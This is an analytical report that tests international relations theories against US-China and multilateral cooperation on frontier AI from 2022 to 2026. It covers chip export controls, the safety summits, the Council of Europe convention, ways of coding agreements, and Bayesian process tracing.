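# Testing International Relations Theories Against the Record of AI Cooperation Since 2023

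## The theories and the events they are tested on

International relations theory is the branch of political science that explains how states behave towards one another when no government stands above them. Much of it tries to explain why states that would gain from working together sometimes do so but often do not. The main schools developed between the 1970s and the 1990s, mostly through work on trade, money and the Cold War. Since late 2022, governments have also been bargaining over advanced artificial intelligence. The United States has restricted the sale of its best AI chips to China, both countries have signed a warning about the technology's dangers, and their presidents have discussed it in person. None of the theories' founders had such a case in mind, so it is a fair test of their theories.

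### What the states are bargaining over

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same underlying model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft a contract. A frontier model of 2023 is ordinary by 2026, so regulators need a more definite criterion. Several use the amount of computation that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out the main thresholds. The European Union's AI Act treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a possible "systemic risk", and an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶, ten times as many. These thresholds are a rough filter, and any fixed number becomes outdated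 as better algorithms get the same ability out of less computation.

An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips or more, running for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. This narrow supply chain gives governments a way to control who gets the chips. Chips are also easier to control than trained models, because a chip has to be shipped across a border, while a model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Researchers quoted by Scholefield and colleagues call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that an outsider can find it, withhold it and count it. It is also very unevenly spread. *A summer of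 AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a United Nations scientific panel's findings that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two around November 2023, and by early 2025 Scholefield and colleagues also listed the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada as having one or something similar. Typically, a company lets the institute's staff use a model, often before release, to test whether it could help someone do things such as break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. In the United States, this access depends on agreements with the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024,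 and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. These tests can reveal dangers but cannot certify that a model is safe, as Britain's institute has acknowledged. The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, but the term "safety institute" still covers them.

Scholefield and colleagues collect three reasons for states to cooperate on AI from researchers who favor cooperation. Harm from an AI system is not confined to the country that built it. Verifying compliance with an agreement probably takes several countries, because the hardware comes from several. A government that fears falling behind will be tempted to skimp on safety unless its competitors hold back too. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, adds that companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest, which weakens any rule that one country makes alone.

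States also have reasons to refuse. A state that is ahead may not want to give up its lead, and one that is behind may suspect that a safety agreement would keep it there. Neither can easily see inside the other's data centres. Many poorer states complain instead that they have too little AI. Organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions before the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with acquiring skills and infrastructure) first. Tanner and colleagues report that most other groups put safety first.

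### The Bletchley and Seoul summits

Two early summits shaped much of what followed. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that general-purpose AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) sets this warning beside the declaration's praise for the technology's "enormous global opportunities". The declaration names cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern but does not oblige anyone to do anything specific. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with contributors from 33 countries, which was published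 in January 2025.

South Korea and Britain jointly held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Companies made the more specific promises there. Sixteen of them, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a plan for managing severe risks before the next summit and to state in the plan what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Ten countries and the European Union separately agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the ministers' statement.

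### The theories

Relative-gains realism, founded on Grieco's (1988) *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, is the most pessimistic of the theories. Grieco argues that with no world government to protect them, states cannot be sure that today's partner will not be tomorrow's enemy, so they care who gains more from a deal as well as whether they gain themselves. In an example Grieco takes from the realist Kenneth Waltz, two states split a gain two to one, and the one with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists" because they watch their rank out of fear that others will rise above them, rather than a wish to rank first. A state will therefore stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large, according to a passage of Grieco's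 that the political scientist Lieshout quotes. The fear is not equally strong between every pair of states, and a partner that is doing well can sometimes compensate one that is not, as when Italy and Ireland received special subsidies for joining the European Monetary System.

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, sets out institutionalism, which starts from much the same self-interested states but is more hopeful about cooperation. Two governments can both want a deal and still miss it, because each doubts that the other will keep its word and because bargaining from scratch takes time and resources. A standing institution gives them a place to bargain, spreads information about who is keeping the rules, and gives a government that will need the same partners next year a reason not to cheat. Keohane's boldest claim is that international regimes, the rules and shared expectations that govern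 a field, are easier to maintain than to create, so they can survive conditions in which nobody could have founded them. Keohane and Grieco disagree about what states fear. Better monitoring may calm a government that fears its partner will cheat, but it does nothing for one that fears an honest partner is growing stronger.

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. Eichengreen (1996), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, traces it to Charles Kindleberger's *The World in Depression* (1973), which blamed the instability of the world economy between the wars on the lack of a dominant power "willing and able" to steady it. In his account, the world economy needed a country that would lend when no others would, and none did. Cohen (2008) opens the chapter *A Really Big Question* with Kindleberger's statement that the world economy needed "a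 stabilizer, one stabilizer". Order benefits every state, but each would rather let others provide it, and only a very large state gains enough to provide it alone. Willingness matters as much as ability, because a country can keep its power but lose interest in maintaining order. Eichengreen observes that other scholars later extended this explanation of one episode to almost every field in which states deal with each other. Economic historians disputed even the original case and blamed poor cooperation instead. Keohane grants that hegemons have often played an important part in creating regimes, but argues that states can create one without a hegemon if their shared interests are important enough and other key conditions are met. Nor does a regime that a hegemon helped to build have to decay when the hegemon declines.

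The theories so far treat each state as a single actor. Domestic-politics theory instead holds that foreign policy follows a country's internal coalitions, elections and lobbies. The classic statement is Putnam (1988), *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, which describes negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains both with foreign governments and with ministries, legislators and interest groups at home, and a deal must be acceptable at both levels. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would pass at home a "win-set". If the two countries' win-sets do not overlap, there is no deal, however much both might gain. A narrow win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject further concessions. A government may also break its word because it lacks the domestic support to keep it, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. The main example is the Bonn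 summit of 1978, where Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth and the United States to free its oil prices. Within each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that the foreigners were asking for. Foreign pressure helped that minority prevail, but would have achieved little without its support.

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on epistemic communities, uses the concept to explain how governments form policy when they are unsure of their own interests. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. When a hard technical problem leaves officials uncertain, they ask these experts to interpret it, and the experts' account shapes what the officials think their country's interests are. If members of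 the same network advise several governments, or take up posts inside ministries and international secretariats, the policies of those countries begin to converge. Protection of the ozone layer is one of the cases in the issue. Haas also acknowledges limits to the experts' influence. In a study of economic planning after the Second World War, the experts could agree only on matters far removed from political disputes, and the distribution of power still limited what they could achieve.

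Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe a life cycle through which standards of proper behaviour spread. In the first stage, norm entrepreneurs, who are convinced that something must change, use existing organisations as a platform and win over a few governments, usually for reasons internal to those countries. Once enough states have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point, and others join in a "cascade" under international pressure, even where nobody at home was demanding it. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. The theory becomes circular, and so impossible to refute, if the only evidence for a norm is the behaviour it is meant to explain.

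Universalist theory holds that rules gain acceptance and effect when all states take part in making them, because governments more readily keep rules they helped write and because a rule that covers everybody leaves fewer places to escape it. The usual starting point is the political scientist John Ruggie's 1992 definition of multilateralism, which Natorski adopts. Under this definition, three or more states coordinate their relations according to general principles that apply to a whole class of actions, regardless of who is acting. Universalists want considerably more than three states to take part, and by their standard AI governance began badly. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined the seven most important international AI initiatives. According to Chesterman, who had worked on the report, it found that seven rich countries belonged to all of them and about a hundred states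 belonged to none.

Global South theories overlap with this view, but they put inequality of power first. One founding text is Stephen Krasner's *Structural Conflict* (1985), a study of struggles between rich and poor countries inside international institutions. Poor states are exposed to markets they do not control, so they press for rules that would shift decisions and resources their way. They press hardest in bodies such as the United Nations General Assembly, where each state has one vote. Rich states prefer to decide things in smaller groups. Applied to AI, the theory implies that states will fight mainly over access to the technology and a say in how it is governed, and less over the dangers of frontier AI.

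These theories are mainly about states, and in this field that focus is open to challenge. Chesterman points out that a handful of private companies decide which frontier models to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release them. Natorski replies in effect that governments still control the international side, because they set the agendas, negotiate the texts and carry them out, however many executives attend. The two claims are compatible, and together they mean that an agreement among states may have no effect on what happens to AI, and that a promise by companies may matter even if no state has signed it.

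### The events

The table runs from the first large American chip controls to early December 2026. For June and July 2026 it follows Tanner and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them |
| 17 October 2023 | The United States tightens the controls |
| 30 October 2023 | The G7 countries publish a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, the product of their Hiroshima Process |
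| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit |
| 21 March 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the United States had proposed |
| 14 May 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI risk in Geneva |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit |
| 1 July 2024 | The General Assembly adopts a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building |
| 5 September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature |
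| 22 September 2024 | UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact, with a commitment to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| 16 November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 20–21 November 2024 | The network of safety institutes meets for the first time, in San Francisco |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump takes office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI |
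| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit; the United States and Britain do not sign its declaration |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its safety institute the AI Security Institute |
| 13 May 2025 | The Trump administration drops a Biden rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries |
| 3 June 2025 | The United States renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
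| 26 July 2025 | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly sets up the scientific panel and the global dialogue in resolution 79/325 |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in South Korea and agree on a trade truce |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to China |
| December 2025 | The United States launches Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths |
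| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, the first of their three meetings this year |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release |
| 15–17 June 2026 | G7 leaders meet AI executives at Évian, France |
| 25–26 June 2026 | Ten new partners join Pax Silica, for a total of 24 |
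| 6–7 July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, open to all 193 member states |
| 17–20 July 2026 | At a Shanghai conference, 29 countries sign the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet again; the United States announces an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents |
| 29 September 2026 | AI companies sign voluntary commitments with Trump at the White House |
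| November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House says six companies will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month |

Throughout the period, the two main rivals have competed over chips but kept talking, and nearly all the agreements reached have been voluntary. Did any of the theories predict this mixture better than the others?

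## Deciding what counts as cooperation

The theories all make claims about cooperation, but people use that word loosely, so we can't tell which theory predicted events best until we define it. When the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, one news site ran the story as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A researcher who relies on headlines like this will find cooperation every few weeks, but will find almost none if only binding treaties count. The definition has to be set before looking at the evidence, because otherwise researchers can pick the one that suits a favourite theory.

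### Harmony, cooperation and discord

The standard definition in the field is Keohane's, which distinguishes cooperation from harmony and discord. In harmony, each government's policy, chosen for its own reasons and without regard to the others, already helps the others get what they want, so nobody needs to negotiate. Without harmony, governments cooperate when they try to adjust their policies to each other's aims and the policies become more compatible. If they do not try, the result is discord, in which each government sees the others' policies as obstacles and holds the others responsible.

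Suppose two governments each pay for research on stopping AI-assisted cyberattacks, purely to protect themselves, and both publish it. Each gains from the other's work without asking for it, which is harmony. The American chip controls are discord, since they are meant to hold back something China wants. If one government made a company delay a dangerous model at the other's request, that would be cooperation.

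Cooperation in this sense arises only where policies conflict or might conflict, and threats can produce it. Keohane cites studies of international crises and game experiments in which strategies that mixed threats and punishments with promises often worked better than persuasion and good example alone. A concession that the United States extracted from China by withholding chips would therefore count. So would a change that nobody negotiated, such as a government dropping a policy because it expected a partner to object.

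A joint declaration may not count as harmony, cooperation or discord, because Keohane's definition concerns the policies a government has "actually followed", and a declaration is only a text. The governments that sign it may continue policies that already helped one another, continue to obstruct one another, or start to adjust, and their signatures don't show which. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China about two weeks after tightening its chip controls, and the discord over chips continued. Diplomats do accommodate each other when they draft such a text, but mostly over its wording.

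### Five questions to ask of an agreement

Agreements differ greatly in form, which may affect whether anyone acts on them. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how law-like an agreement is along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which the agreement legally binds the parties, so that a state injured by a breach can make a legal claim and not merely complain. Precision is how clearly the rules define the required conduct. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or an international secretariat, to apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

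Each dimension can be high while the others are low. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise, but its parties stated that it was not legally binding.

For AI agreements it helps to split delegation into monitoring and enforcement, because an agreement can easily have reports without penalties, and because parties can watch one another without appointing anybody. That gives four questions about form, and a fifth about effects:

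1. Whom does it bind? The answer may be states, companies or nobody. Escape clauses matter here too, since a duty to act "as appropriate" is weaker than an unconditional one.
2. How precise is the duty? A good check is whether an outsider could tell that a party had broken it. Vagueness costs more between states than inside one, because there is seldom a court to settle the meaning and the parties interpret the rule for themselves.
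3. Does anyone monitor it? Self-reporting counts for something, and inspection by outsiders for more.
4. Does anyone enforce it? It would be too strict to demand a world police force, since, as Abbott and colleagues point out, virtually no international institution has one. Retaliation by the injured party, such as withdrawing an equivalent trade concession, is enough.
5. What behaviour changed? This means changed compared with what the parties would have done anyway.

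A precise rule is not necessarily a demanding one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A speed limit of 55 would not slow them down, but a sign reading "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40. A binding form does not guarantee an effect either. States expect some formally binding treaties to lapse in practice once interests change.

For this reason, the fifth question has to stay separate from the other four. Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition of legalisation because including it would make it impossible to ask whether legal form improves compliance. The fifth question is also by far the hardest to answer, since nobody can observe what a party would have done without the agreement. Keeping a promise proves little by itself, because a party can promise what it was already doing. Useful evidence includes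 plans that a government or company announced before the negotiations, the timing of any change, and the conduct of similar parties that did not sign.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law looks strongest on paper. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, calls it the first legally binding international treaty in the field. The member states drafted it with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, but China did not take part.

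The treaty does not yet bind anyone. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 20 states and the European Union had signed by late October 2026, most recently Albania in June. Signing only expresses an intention, and a signatory accepts the duties when it ratifies. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026, although the United States and Britain had signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024.

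Under the treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024), five signatories must ratify, including at least three member states of the Council. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. The European Union is not a member state of the Council, so at least four more ratifications are needed, including three from member states. Even if all four had arrived on 5 December 2026, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 April 2027.

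Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty exempts much of what worries people about frontier AI. The treaty does not cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a frontier model and study it internally without coming under the treaty.

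For private companies in general, each party chooses between applying the treaty's principles to them directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will do the former and Ukraine the latter. The European Union, the only party to ratify, declared that it would apply the principles to companies mainly through its AI Act, which it had adopted in June 2024, almost three months before the treaty opened for signature. The treaty allows parties to rely on existing laws, since most of its articles require them to "adopt or maintain" measures.

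Monitoring is fairly light. Each party must report on its activities within two years of joining, and periodically after that, to a conference of the parties' own representatives. Each party must also have an independent national body to oversee compliance. There is no international court, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. Any party can leave on roughly three months' notice.

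In Abbott and colleagues' terms, this is high obligation with low precision and low delegation, the same combination they find in the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The comparison offers some encouragement, because the ozone convention was mostly general language, but two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, with precise and elaborate rules. The AI convention's preamble also leaves room for further instruments, though so far there is no sign of an equivalent protocol for AI.

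### Five agreements coded

The table applies the five questions to the convention and four other agreements, as of early December 2026.

| Agreement | Whom it binds | Precision | Monitoring | Enforcement | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nobody; 28 countries and the EU signed | Low | None | None | None traceable to the text |
| Seoul company pledges, May 2024 | Nobody legally; 16 companies promised | Medium: a document and a deadline, but each company sets its own risk limit | No official monitor, though anyone can check whether a plan is public | None | Possible; depends on what each company would have done anyway |
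| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Nobody yet; later, the parties that ratify | Low | Reports to the other parties and national oversight bodies, once in force | No international court or penalty | None shown |
| UN resolution on a scientific panel, August 2025 | No state | High for the new UN bodies, none for national AI policy | None of states' conduct | None | A new panel exists; no national AI policy had to change |
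| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Two governments, politically | Low | None announced | None announced | None shown by the announcement |

Some of these entries are open to argument. A more generous coder would attribute the *International AI Safety Report* to the Bletchley Declaration, since the report might not exist without the summit. The table attributes it to the summit instead, because the governments could have commissioned it without the declaration. The Seoul pledges have no legal force, but they are more precise about frontier models than anything in the convention. Both governments published almost identical wording on the incident channel, and neither defined an incident. A channel counts as cooperation once one government uses it to give the other information it would otherwise have withheld.

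### How the measure changes the verdict

If international meetings and jointly agreed texts count as cooperation, the record favours institutionalism. They make up 22 of the 33 events in the timeline from October 2022 to December 2026, and all 22 come after a first year in which the only events were American export controls. Anyone who expected rivalry to prevent such meetings and agreements would have to explain them.

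If cooperation requires a change in behaviour, the same record favours realism. None of the five agreements in the table is clear evidence that a government changed its AI policy to accommodate another. By contrast, the chip controls that the United States imposed on its own changed what Nvidia could sell and what Chinese companies could buy.

Neither count is enough to confirm a theory. The 22 events are also a selection, and a longer list would give a different number. Keohane claims that institutions change what governments do, so the existence of many documents does not confirm institutionalism. If governments signed a hundred declarations and carried on as before, that would be evidence against the theory. An empty last column is not strong evidence for relative-gains realism either, because fear that a partner will gain more is only one reason to refuse a deal. Cooperation may also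 be missing because a legislature objects, because governments see too little danger to justify the effort, or because the agreement is only ten weeks old, as the incident channel is.

In the rest of this report, states or firms cooperate when they change what they would otherwise do in order to accommodate one another. The change must affect what somebody builds, tests, sells, restricts or discloses, so agreeing on words or attending a meeting is not enough. Institutionalists can hardly object to this standard, since it follows Keohane's own, and Keohane hoped that realists would accept it too because it takes conflict as the starting point. The coding records legal form separately, as a possible cause of cooperation.

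The strict measure can miss slow effects. Keohane warns against coding acts of cooperation one at a time, because each act changes the expectations surrounding the next. Abbott and colleagues describe how the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was openly aspirational, preceded binding covenants. A coder in 1950 would have left its last column blank, which was correct at the time. The sensible precaution is to date every entry, revisit it later, and code chains of related events (for instance, Bletchley, Seoul and the network of institutes) as well as each event alone.

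Classifying an event as cooperation also requires a judgement about motives. President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China changed US policy on the subject where the two countries had been most at odds. It counts as cooperation if Trump made it to accommodate Beijing, but not if he only wanted to please Nvidia or keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips. The announcement would look the same in all three cases, so a coder needs evidence of how the decision came about.

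## Deriving rival predictions and weighing evidence from few cases

Process tracing tests an explanation of a decision by checking whether the sequence of steps the explanation implies took place in a single case. If President Trump released the H200 chip to accommodate Beijing, Chinese officials must have wanted it, and somebody probably raised it in the trade talks. If he did it for Nvidia, there should be signs that the company lobbied for it, and the timing of the decision should follow the lobbying more closely than the talks.

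Testing a whole theory works the same way, in a fixed order. The researcher writes down what each theory predicts before looking at the outcome, looks for observations on which the theories' predictions differ, estimates how probable those observations would be if each theory were true, and then checks what happened and adjusts the odds on each theory. Outcomes are easier to find than predictions, but a researcher who starts from the outcome can usually make any theory fit.

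### Writing the predictions down

A prediction needs to specify the actors, their behaviour, a deadline and the conditions under which it holds. "Rivalry will limit cooperation on AI" is too vague to refute, whereas "The United States will not sell China its best AI chips before 2027, even though American firms would profit" could turn out to be wrong. The conditions matter because Keohane, for example, expects cooperation only where governments have common interests. If Washington and Beijing saw no shared danger in AI, their failure to cooperate would not count against his institutionalist theory. But the researcher needs evidence of what they saw other than the failure itself.

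| Theory | What it makes likely | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative-gains realism | The United States and China refuse deals that help the rival more, even when both would gain | The leader helps its rival catch up and gets nothing to offset it |
| Institutionalism | States build bodies that share information, and these outlast their founder's interest | The bodies stop working once the founder loses interest |
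| Hegemonic stability theory | Cooperation rises and falls with American willingness to pay for it | Cooperation deepens while the United States withdraws |
| Domestic-politics theory | Policy turns after elections and lobbying | Policy turns with no shift at home |
| Epistemic communities | Governments that the same experts advise adopt similar policies | Policies converge before the advice, or against it |
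| Norm life cycle | After a tipping point, states adopt a standard that nobody at home demanded | Early adopters drop the standard and no one objects |
| Universalist theory | States obey rules they helped to write more than rules made by a small club | Outsiders follow the club's rules and ignore the United Nations' |
| Global South theories | Poorer states press for access and a voice | Poorer states put frontier dangers first |

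Realism, institutionalism and theories of domestic politics are all consistent with two rivals signing a declaration that imposes no obligations, so the Bletchley Declaration doesn't help a researcher choose between them. That requires discriminating evidence, an observation that is much more likely under one theory than under its rival. The safety institutes are more promising, because institutionalism and hegemonic stability theory predict different outcomes for such bodies when American support changes.

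Anyone who draws up this table in December 2026 already knows many of the outcomes. Working from the founding texts partly protects against hindsight, since Grieco and Keohane wrote in the 1980s and could not tailor their arguments to AI. But hindsight can still influence how someone translates "relative gains" into predictions about chips and hotlines. One safeguard is to have a supporter of each theory write its row, preferably for decisions that governments have yet to make.

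### Four kinds of test

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence into four kinds of test, according to how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. The table applies them to the claim that Trump released the H200 to accommodate Beijing. All the probabilities in it are assumptions chosen to show how the tests differ.

| Test | Evidence to look for | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Odds if found | Odds if not found |
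|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The announcement came within six weeks of the trade truce | 0.6 | 0.5 | × 1.2 | × 0.8 |
| Hoop | Chinese officials wanted the chip | 0.95 | 0.6 | × 1.6 | × 0.13 |
| Smoking gun | An American negotiating paper offers the chip in return for a concession | 0.3 | 0.02 | × 15 | × 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | Complete records show that exchange and show that Nvidia's lobbying had failed | 0.95 | 0.02 | × 47.5 | × 0.05 |

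A straw-in-the-wind test slightly raises or lowers the odds that the claim is true. A hoop test is one the claim must pass to remain plausible. If Beijing never wanted the chip, the claim is very unlikely, but even if Beijing did want it, Trump could still have acted for Nvidia. Finding smoking-gun evidence strongly supports the claim, while failing to find it only weakens the claim. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, gives the example of a murder suspect found holding a recently fired gun. Most murderers are not found that way, so the absence of a gun does not clear a suspect. A doubly decisive test would confirm one explanation and rule out the others, but BetterEvaluation warns that evidence this good is rarely available.

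Strictly, passing a hoop test is necessary for a claim, and passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient for it. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, notes that these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, the mathematics of revising beliefs in light of evidence. Probabilities suit real archives better than strict necessity does, because files go missing and officials lie. The less a researcher can trust the records, the closer a hoop or smoking-gun test comes to being a straw-in-the-wind test.

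The explanations may also both be true. Trump could have wanted to please Nvidia and Beijing at once, much as the governments at the 1978 Bonn summit yielded to both foreign pressure and domestic lobbies. The *2019 Addendum* to David Collier's article on process tracing credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with describing three ways rival explanations can relate to each other besides being mutually exclusive. A researcher should therefore add "both" as a separate hypothesis. Otherwise, evidence for Nvidia's lobbying will wrongly seem to count against a concession to China.

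### Worked example: the incident channel

The last two columns of the table come from a single rule:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds measure how much more credible one theory is than another before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. A researcher who starts with even odds between institutionalism and relative-gains realism can weigh this evidence by estimating how likely the two governments were, under each theory, to announce such a channel by the end of 2026. If the estimates are 0.6 under institutionalism and 0.3 under realism, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the odds move from 1:1 to 2:1 in favor of institutionalism. If these are the only two candidates,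 the probability of institutionalism rises from 50% to 67%.

Both inputs are judgements, and a realist could reasonably object to the 0.3. In Grieco's theory, states refuse deals that help a rival more than themselves, but a hotline helps both sides about equally. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963, when they were bitter rivals, which suggests that rivalry is compatible with hotlines. The best argument for a low figure is that an honest report of an incident would reveal something about what a country's models can do.

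The result also depends on how the researcher describes the observation. Neither government defined what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what either side would tell the other. Institutionalists value institutions for the information they supply, so they should find a channel with no agreed content less likely than a working one. A researcher could reasonably give "an announced channel with nothing defined" a probability of 0.4 under institutionalism and 0.5 under realism, and the evidence would then slightly favour realism.

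| Assumed likelihoods (institutionalism, realism) | Ratio | Institutionalism, starting from 50% | Institutionalism, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3 | 2 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 29% |
| 0.6, 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 67% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.8 | 44% | 21% |

The probability of institutionalism ranges from 21% to 86%, depending on the assumptions. The arithmetic can't settle the dispute, but both sides can use it to find which number they disagree about and what evidence to look for next. If one government used the channel to disclose an incident that the other had not known about, that would be close to smoking-gun evidence for institutionalism. Assuming a disclosure within a year has a likelihood of 0.3 under institutionalism and 0.03 under its rival, it would multiply the odds in favor of institutionalism by 10. A year without a disclosure would change the odds much less,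 multiplying them by about 0.72 (0.7 divided by 0.97).

A likelihood ratio of 2 doesn't show that either theory predicted the evidence well, because likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.01 give the same ratio. If domestic-politics theory had implied a 0.9 probability for the channel, the evidence would have strengthened it relative to both of the other theories.

### Counting separate decisions

Many weak pieces of evidence can together strongly support a theory. Ten observations with a likelihood ratio of 2 each multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises a researcher's confidence in the theory from 50% to 99.9%. But this calculation is correct only if the observations are independent, meaning that once a theory is assumed true, learning one of them doesn't change the probability of the others. If all ten stem from only three separate decisions, and the other seven follow automatically, the product is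 2³, or 8, and the researcher's confidence should rise only to 89%.

The AI record has many such chains. The Global Digital Compact's promise of a UN scientific panel and dialogue, the resolution that set them up and the dialogue's first meeting are mostly one decision and its execution. Similarly, the American and Chinese presidents' three meetings in 2026 are not three independent tests of whether rivals talk. Cases from different countries can also depend on one another, because governments imitate each other. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in the 1880s that societies with the same custom may have copied it from one another. Several governments created safety institutes soon after Britain and the United States did, and some of them were surely following the example.

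The remedy is to estimate each new observation's likelihood given the ones already counted. After the Compact, the General Assembly was fairly likely to set up the panel under every theory, so the resolution has a likelihood ratio near 1. Follow-up events still carry some information because governments sometimes break promises. If each of the seven follow-up events had a ratio of 1.1, the total would rise from 8 to about 16, far below 1,024.

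### Too many explanations and badly chosen cases

In 1971 the political scientist Arend Lijphart described the main problem in comparing countries as having many variables and few cases. Early 2025 illustrates this problem. In January the American presidency changed hands, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones, and the first *International AI Safety Report* came out. In February the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Domestic politics or fear of China's gains could explain the refusal, and the experts' report evidently did not prevent it. It is impossible to tell from one refusal which cause mattered, or whether the report would have had more influence in a calmer month. Lijphart recommended finding more cases, using fewer variables, or comparing cases that are alike in most respects. Finding more cases is hard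 for frontier AI because only two countries are near the front.

In 1975 the psychologist Donald Campbell, who had once dismissed single-case studies as almost worthless, argued that one case can provide many tests of a theory because the theory implies many things about it. If lobbying explains a change in chip policy, then particular firms should have asked for the change and met with officials before it happened, and the new rule should match what they wanted. This reasoning is the main justification for process tracing. But the extra observations come from the same event and often from the same documents, so the independence problem applies to them too.

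Researchers can also spoil a comparison by choosing cases for their outcome. Barbara Geddes showed this in 1990 with research on economic growth. Scholars who studied only fast-growing countries such as South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments repressed labour, had concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes added developing countries that had grown slowly, the pattern disappeared. Studying AI cooperation through summits and agreements creates the same problem, because the governments involved had already decided to cooperate. Timelines rarely include proposals that a government rejected. It is better to choose cases by opportunity, for example by taking every meeting of American and Chinese leaders since October 2022, including any at which AI never came up.

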